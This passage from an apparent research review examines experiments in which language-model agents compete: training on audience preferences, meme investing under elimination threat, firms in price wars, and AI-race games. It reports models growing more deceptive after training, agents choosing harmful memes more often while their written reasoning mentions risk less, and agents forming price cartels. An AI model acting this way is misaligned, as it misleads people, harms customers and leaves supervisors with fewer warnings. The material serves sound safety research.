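*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to validate a simulation with so many invented parts. Its language-model agents play organizations (six AI companies, four kinds of funder and a regulator), while consumers follow fixed rules. Over 40 simulated months, the companies compete on benchmarks, the standard tests AI developers use to compare their models. Dave and colleagues asked whether keeping a benchmark's questions private makes its scores a better predictor of user satisfaction.

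Keeping the test private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten of the thirteen benchmarks and widened it on three. The gap can widen because a private test may weight skills differently from the public one. Suppose a model rates 0.5 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning. A public test that gives knowledge 70 percent of the weight scores it at 0.59, and a private test that weights the two skills equally scores it at 0.65. User satisfaction is the same in both cases, so if the public score was already too high, the private score is even further off.

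Dave and colleagues ask separately whether the simulation is a reasonable way to study the question and whether this finding holds up in it. For the first, they classify each assumption as calibrated, anchored in outside evidence or stipulated. For the second, they replaced the language models with simple written rules, and the two versions agreed on the direction of the change for twelve of the thirteen benchmarks. In another rule-based version, the tests were private but the weights stayed the same. The gap on each benchmark widened in 40 to 70 percent of those runs, about what chance would produce, whereas the three gaps in the main result had widened in all ten runs with language models. Three runs with each of two other language models also supported the finding.

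Comparing language models with written rules is a substitution test, but an easy one to pass, because most of the result comes from the scoring formula, which is the same whichever runs the companies. In a small comparison on another question, the effect on market concentration went in one direction with rules and the opposite direction with language models. As with Gode and Sunder's random traders, whether the agents matter can depend on the outcome measured.

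Dave and colleagues acknowledge the protocol's limits. They calculate user satisfaction with a formula, and if they count only the users who care most about safety, four of the thirteen results switch from narrowing to widening or the reverse. They have no real benchmark market in which to test the finding, so they present it as a hypothesis.

A simulation of competitive drift would probably use language models in both ways. If a language model plays the board in Critch's example of the automated chief executive, researchers should compare its decisions with those of real directors who have the same reports and deadlines. If one plays the chief executive, it should be the AI system that a company would deploy, with the same tools and permissions.

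## Experiments that put language-model agents in competition

Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 each contain part of what a simulation of competitive drift would need. In one, an audience's choices determine what a language model learns. In the other three, respectively, agents work under threat of elimination, run firms that can go bankrupt, and race a rival to develop a technology.

### Learning from what an audience chooses

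In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether training language models to win over an audience also makes them less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

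For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by gpt-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages.

Another language model, gpt-4o, then checked messages about 1,024 new items for five kinds of harm. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 88 of 100 sampled messages. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

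| Flagged messages (%) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

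Harm rose in nine of the ten cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media disinformation, which rose 188.6 percent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from about 80 posts to 57. The 14 percent rise in Llama's misleading sales pitches amounts to three or four more pitches in 1,024.

Relative figures can exaggerate the overall change, because any increase looks large against a small starting rate. The relative increase in social media disinformation averaged 71 percent across both models and both training methods, but the average rate rose only from 4.7 to 5.2 percent, or by about a tenth. The measure also counts any number that does not appear in the source as disinformation. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article gave at least 78, and this error counts the same as a wholly invented statistic.

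The two models' rates of social media disinformation started six points apart but were nearly the same after text feedback. An agent-agnostic process could have this effect, with the audience's preferences moving different models toward the same rate. But the convergence may be a coincidence, since none of the other four measures shows one as clear.

El and Zou's main experiment used simulated people with short biographies. They repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation still rose for both models under both training methods, but unsafe encouragement and social media disinformation fell in most cases. Across all combinations of model, training method and measure, harm rose in 18 of 20 cases with the biographies and in 13 of 20 with the demographic descriptions.

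El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent, close to the result with simulated customers. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to people. Real customers, who can recognize and punish a false claim, might still have taught the model to be more accurate.

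The experiment mainly tests whether harm can increase when nobody intends it, and the results suggest that it can. The cause is less clear, because El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches increased under both training methods, although their win rate with the audience rose by about half a point at most. Some of the increase might therefore come from training a model on its own writing, whatever the audience likes. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate this effect from the effect of selecting messages the audience prefers.

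The models also didn't compete with each other, since both messages in each pair came from the same model. El and Zou trained each model on the data only once, which isn't enough to tell whether misrepresentation would compound, rise steadily or level off after the first round. If each round raised Llama's rate by 14 percent of its current value, as the first did, ten rounds would take it from 2.3 to about 8.5 percent. If each round instead added the same number of percentage points as the first, the rate would reach 5.5 percent.

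A rule outside the model stopped one experiment. When El and Zou tried to train gpt-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media jobs.

### Threatening agents with elimination

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten language models invest in internet memes. In each round, an agent read a news article and an online discussion about a real event, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. Popular posts earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or presented a false claim about a public figure as fact.

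In the normal condition, the agent's goal was to grow its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. In the pressure condition, the target was 50,000, the prompt described a losing streak, and the agent faced elimination if its karma fell to 10,000. The share of harmful choices was higher under pressure in all ten models. On average, it rose from 43 to 58 percent, an increase of 14.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 10.4 to 19.3).

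Sakib and colleagues then varied each part of the prompt separately with three of the models. Raising the target, using threatening language, and instructing agents to pursue karma aggressively each made no clear difference. Adding an elimination rule in calm language raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent. The elimination rule also increased harmful choices in an earlier version of this test, but by 20 percentage points instead of 9, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

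When the same three models advised a client under the same pressure, they recommended harmful memes even more often than when they invested for themselves, by 9 points on average, so self-protection alone does not explain their choices.

Pressure moved every model in the same direction, but the models started from very different levels. Without pressure, Gemini 3 Flash chose harmful memes 26 percent of the time and Gemma3-12B 79 percent. When the variation in the published averages is split as in a substitution test, the choice of model accounts for 81 percent, pressure for 16 percent and their interaction for 3 percent. Without the two Gemma models, the choice of model accounts for only 34 percent and pressure for 56 percent. The shares therefore depend on which agents the experimenter includes, as well as on which structures.

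The increase appeared at once, as the models reacted to a sentence in the prompt before anyone had lost anything. Sakib and colleagues fitted a trend line to each model's choices in each condition and found no significant trend in any of the 20 cases. The runs were too short to rule out a trend in any single model. Without pressure, for instance, Gemini 3 Flash's harmful share rose by about 2 points per round, but the rise was not statistically significant. Under pressure, five of the ten trends were upward and five downward, so the models showed no sign of a common drift.

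A separate tournament put all ten agents in the same market. The three with the most karma at the end had chosen harmful memes in 22 to 23 percent of rounds, and the two with the least had done so in about 90 percent. Sakib and colleagues conclude that ethical agents win, but their reward settings largely guarantee this. A harmless meme with a base value of b, posted in the right community, earns 6b. A harmful one also earns 6b if it stays up, but moderators remove it 30 percent of the time, and the agent then loses 4b. Its expected value is

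0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

which is half as much. Harmful memes had slightly higher base values, but not enough to make up the difference. The best harmful option was worth 2,854 karma on average and the best harmless one 5,425, and the harmless one was better in all 98 events. If moderators never removed anything, the same formula would make the best harmful meme worth about 5,700, and recklessness would pay slightly better. A platform with very little moderation could therefore favor the opposite kind of agent.

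In the tournament that Sakib and colleagues ran, the threat of elimination made individual agents more harmful, but no agent was actually eliminated. Competitive drift depends on actual elimination, which would have reduced harm under the settings they chose. If copies of the two top-ranked agents had replaced the two lowest-ranked and behaved like the originals, the average share of harmful choices would have fallen from 46 to 33 percent.

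Agents chose harmful memes 63 percent of the time after moderators had removed their last post, and 35 percent of the time after a round without a removal. Sakib and colleagues take this as evidence that punishment doesn't deter the agents. But the agents that choose harmful memes most often also have the most posts removed, so the comparison is partly between agents that already differed in how often they chose harmful memes. Better evidence is that harmful choices did not fall when the researchers raised the announced removal rate from 30 to 50 percent.

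When GPT-5.1 chose a harmful meme, its written reasoning mentioned some harm or risk every time without pressure, but only 43 percent of the time under pressure. Several other models showed a similar drop, although Gemma3-27B mentioned harm or risk more often under pressure. Sakib and colleagues detected these mentions with a list of words such as "risky" and "offensive", and the results agreed only moderately with the judgments of three language models. Where these mentions dropped, a supervisor who relied on the written reasoning would have received fewer warnings as harmful choices became more common.

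### Five firms selling the same product

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) is the closest of the four to a substitution test. It kept a market's rules the same and changed which language model ran the firms, then repeated this under more and less intense competition.

Five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each day a firm sets a price, decides how much stock to buy at 1 per unit, and pays an overhead of 2 and a tax of 5 percent on its cash. About 30 customers arrive, and each compares a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm starts with 500 in cash and closes permanently if its cash falls below zero.

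When customers compared three firms, the outcome depended on which model ran the firms. With Gemini 3 Flash, 87 percent of firms went bankrupt, compared with 67 percent with GPT 5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini firms undercut one another until most had failed, and the survivors then raised prices to more than three times the unit cost. The Sonnet firms settled on prices of about twice the unit cost.

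Karten and colleagues also told some firms to keep their prices above cost and not match competitors' price cuts. When customers compared three firms and three of the five firms had this instruction, more than 80 percent of firms still failed with both Gemini and GPT. When all five Gemini firms had the instruction, the bankruptcy rate fell to 7 percent. Instructing a majority of firms was not enough in this market, which fits Critch's doubts about changing agents one at a time.

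When customers compared all five firms, the bankruptcy rate stayed above 65 percent for every model, even when all five firms were told to hold their prices. The market's structure seems to decide the outcome, regardless of the model. Karten and colleagues attribute the failures to stronger undercutting, but the way the market divides customers could bankrupt firms at this rate without any undercutting.

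Suppose the five firms charge five different prices, all above cost, and never change them. The table shows how many of the 30 daily customers each firm can expect if it has enough stock.

| Firm | Customers compare 1 firm | Customers compare 3 firms | Customers compare 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Second cheapest | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third cheapest | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth cheapest | 6 | 0 | 0 |
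| Most expensive | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone sees every price, the cheapest firm gets all the customers and the other four eventually close, even if they price sensibly. The bankruptcy rate is then 80 percent without a price war. The four firms can survive only by matching the lowest price, but the instruction not to follow competitors discourages this. The high rate is still an effect of structure, but it does not show that the firms ignored the instruction. Nor does it show that restraint is impossible, since five firms that agreed on a single price might all have survived.

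The tax on cash speeds up the failures. Under the published profit formula, a firm that sells nothing runs out of money on day 51. Without the tax, it would last about 250 days, giving it much more time to correct a mistake.

The bankruptcy rates come from only three runs per condition with five firms each, so 87, 67 and 0 percent mean that 13, 10 and 0 of 15 firms failed. The 15 firms are not independent observations, since one firm's price cut can bankrupt the other four. The difference between Gemini and Sonnet held in every run, because 13 failures out of 15 require at least three per run. But if the two models were equally prone to bankruptcy, all three runs of one would still turn out worse than all three runs of the other by chance about one time in ten.

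GPT's result is harder to interpret because ten failures could mean that about three firms failed in each run, or that all five failed in two runs and none in the third. In the second case, the same model would sometimes produce a stable market and sometimes a collapse. Thirty runs for each model would resolve most of this uncertainty. The finding for markets where customers see every price is better supported, since it holds for all three models.

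Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market stable. In markets that mixed trained and untrained firms, the survival rate of the untrained ones rose from 0 to 68 percent, so changing some agents helped the others. These training markets lasted only 32 days. A firm with the usual starting cash would survive that long without buying or selling anything, so the result shows that firms no longer lost money quickly, not that they could stay in business for a year.

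A second market in the same study tests deception instead of price competition. One dishonest seller lists bad used cars under several names and adopts a new name when its reputation drops. It controlled nine of the twelve seller names but took only 10 to 17 percent of revenue, because buyers declined many of the listings.

Language-model firms sometimes collude instead of undercutting one another. Karten and colleagues cite Vending-Bench Arena, a competition between AI-run vending businesses, in which leading models formed price cartels. Cartels harm customers, but they also let agents escape competitive pressure by cooperating. Agents might cooperate in the same way to keep a safety rule that costs them money.

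### A race to develop AI

The last experiment uses a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) devised in *To regulate or not* to study competition between AI developers. Companies race through a number of development steps to win a large prize. A company that follows safety procedures pays a cost and moves at speed 1. One that ignores them moves faster, at speed s, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Companies tend to copy others that earn more, so the more profitable strategy spreads.

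Two conditions determine what happens when the prize matters much more than earnings along the way. If every company is unsafe, prizes arrive s times as fast but survive only with probability 1 − p. Everyone is better off safe when s(1 − p) is below 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

Safe development spreads only under a stricter condition. Take the prize per unit of time as 1. A safe company gets half of it against another safe company and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets s(1 − p) against a safe one and half of that against another unsafe one. If half of its rivals are of each kind, being safe pays better when

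p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all the companies would do better if they were all safe, but competition makes them unsafe. Below 33 percent, every company does better under unsafe development, though the calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. In long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize, Han and colleagues found some cases in which companies would do better if they were less cautious.

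Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned an AI race into a game for two people. In each round, both players choose either Safe, which moves them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5. Choosing Safe earns a player 1 point if the other player also chooses Safe and 0.6 if not. Choosing Unsafe earns 2.4 points against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. When the race ends, the player who is ahead wins 100 points, or the two split them if they are level.

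The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the maximum risk, which Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. A player who finishes behind faces no risk and keeps the points from each round. The table gives the expected totals in a nine-round race between players who never change their choice.

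| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

At 60 percent, a player does best by matching the other. Two safe players get 59 points each, but a safe player who meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing. If half of a player's opponents are unsafe, safe play averages 32 points and unsafe play 38, so unsafe play spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. At 90 percent, with the same mix of opponents, safe play still averages 32 points, but unsafe play averages less than 10.

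An evolutionary model of the game, which also includes players who copy their opponent's last move, predicts the same jump. In the model, unsafe choices make up 99.2 percent of play at the lowest risk level, 98.0 percent at the middle level and 1.9 percent at the highest.

People did not behave as the model predicted. Among about 340 participants recruited online, the share of unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 percent risks, and a separate measure of willingness to take risks did not predict who would play unsafely. The evolutionary model fits the human data best when selection is very weak. At the selection strength used for the prediction, a player who earns 50 points less than another is almost certain to copy the other's strategy. At the best-fitting strength, the chance is 62 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if payoffs had no effect.

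Fernández Domingos and Han had planned those two tests in advance. In later, exploratory analyses, they found that people responded to their opponents. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because the effect of being ahead or behind was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

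In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, each racing copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent. In the rates published by risk level, which cover five of the models, the choice of model accounts for 84 percent of the variation and the level of risk for 9 percent.

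Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Its average of 33 percent across levels implies that it rarely chose Unsafe at the middle level either. If so, its two copies reached the best joint outcome at every level, including the one where the evolutionary model predicts mutual harm. They did this without communicating, though a model's own copy is an unusually predictable opponent.

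People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the choices into eleven common patterns of play, and all eleven appeared among the human participants, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns. So a model whose average is close to the human average, such as GPT-5.4-nano, can still be a poor stand-in for a population of people.

Pham and colleagues varied the agents' instructions by describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the most reckless raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 84 percent of the time with no description and about 3 percent with a cautious one. This supports Christiano's view that AI systems can follow their owners' wishes under competition. But a cautious company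 that lost a race still played in the next one. If losing had put it out of business, its owner might have chosen a different instruction.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano's unsafe share was 16 percent with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83 and 87 percent. The payoffs also change with the number of companies, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

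Before interpreting a model's choices, Pham and colleagues tested whether it could follow the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and could always look up the payoff for a single round. But it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. A model that makes these errors may choose Unsafe because it has misjudged the state of the race, in which case its choice would be weak evidence about the effect of competitive pressure.

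The audit is a good idea, but Pham and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, which is not one of the seven models in their main comparison with people. Qwen's errors therefore don't tell us whether Claude or Gemini understood the race. Pham and colleagues present their behavioral results as exploratory. The wording of the game also affected play, as Ye and colleagues found with the prisoner's dilemma.

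### What each experiment varied

The four experiments differ in what they count as structure, so their results can't simply be added together.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Structure or agents? | Human control measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Tasks and instructions | Training on an audience's choices, two models, two audiences | Harm usually rose in both models, but not on every measure | No |
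| Sakib and colleagues | Events, memes and payoffs | Threat of elimination, ten models | Structure set the direction of the change, agents the level of harm | No |
| Karten and colleagues | Five firms, costs and starting cash | Model, number of firms customers compare, number of firms told to hold prices | Agents when customers compared three firms, structure when they compared five | No |
| Pham and colleagues | Points for each choice in two-player races, and the prize | Model, risk, instructions, number of companies | Agents | No |

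Harmful posts, bankruptcies and unsafe choices may be bad, but they don't mean that people have lost control. None of the experiments includes an owner who can inspect and reverse an agent's decisions.

With a small change, the market in *Agent Bazaar* could include firms that require a human owner to approve each price change, which would delay the change by a day. Owners could drop the requirement at any time. The experimenter would record how many did so, how many firms with the requirement went bankrupt, and whether owners restored it when competition eased. This would test Critch's example of a company board that stops reviewing its automated chief executive, with real people making the choice he describes.

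### Repetition and later generations

Some of these results held up when the same researchers tested them again, including El and Zou's on populism and misrepresentation and Sakib and colleagues' on the elimination rule. Pham and colleagues recalculated the main human results on the AI race and matched the published figures almost exactly. This confirms the calculation but adds no new participants, and Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote the language-model study.

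A test of competitive drift has to let the results of one round determine which agents take part in the next. El and Zou cite research on cultural evolution among language models, including Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural evolution of cooperation among LLM agents* (2024), as showing that repeated interaction can produce cooperation and social norms. Repetition alone therefore need not lead to a race to the bottom.

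The payoffs of the AI race suggest what a longer experiment might find. Suppose an industry contains companies that are always safe and others that are always unsafe, they meet at random, and whichever kind earns more grows. Let x be the share of unsafe companies. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, the two kinds earn the same when

59(1 − x) + 5.4x = 48.6(1 − x) + 27.2x

which gives x = 0.32. If the industry starts with 25 percent unsafe companies, they disappear. If it starts with 40 percent, they take over. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe companies take over from any starting share, and at 90 percent they do so only if they already make up more than 97 percent of the industry.

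At the middle level of risk, then, the structure and the payoffs are the same in both industries, and the starting mix of agents determines which way the industry moves. GPT-5-nano and the Gemini models would suit a test of this because they played so differently against their own copies. An experimenter could start with several mixtures of the two, replace the companies that earn least with copies of those that earn most, and see whether a threshold like 32 percent appears when the companies can react to one another.
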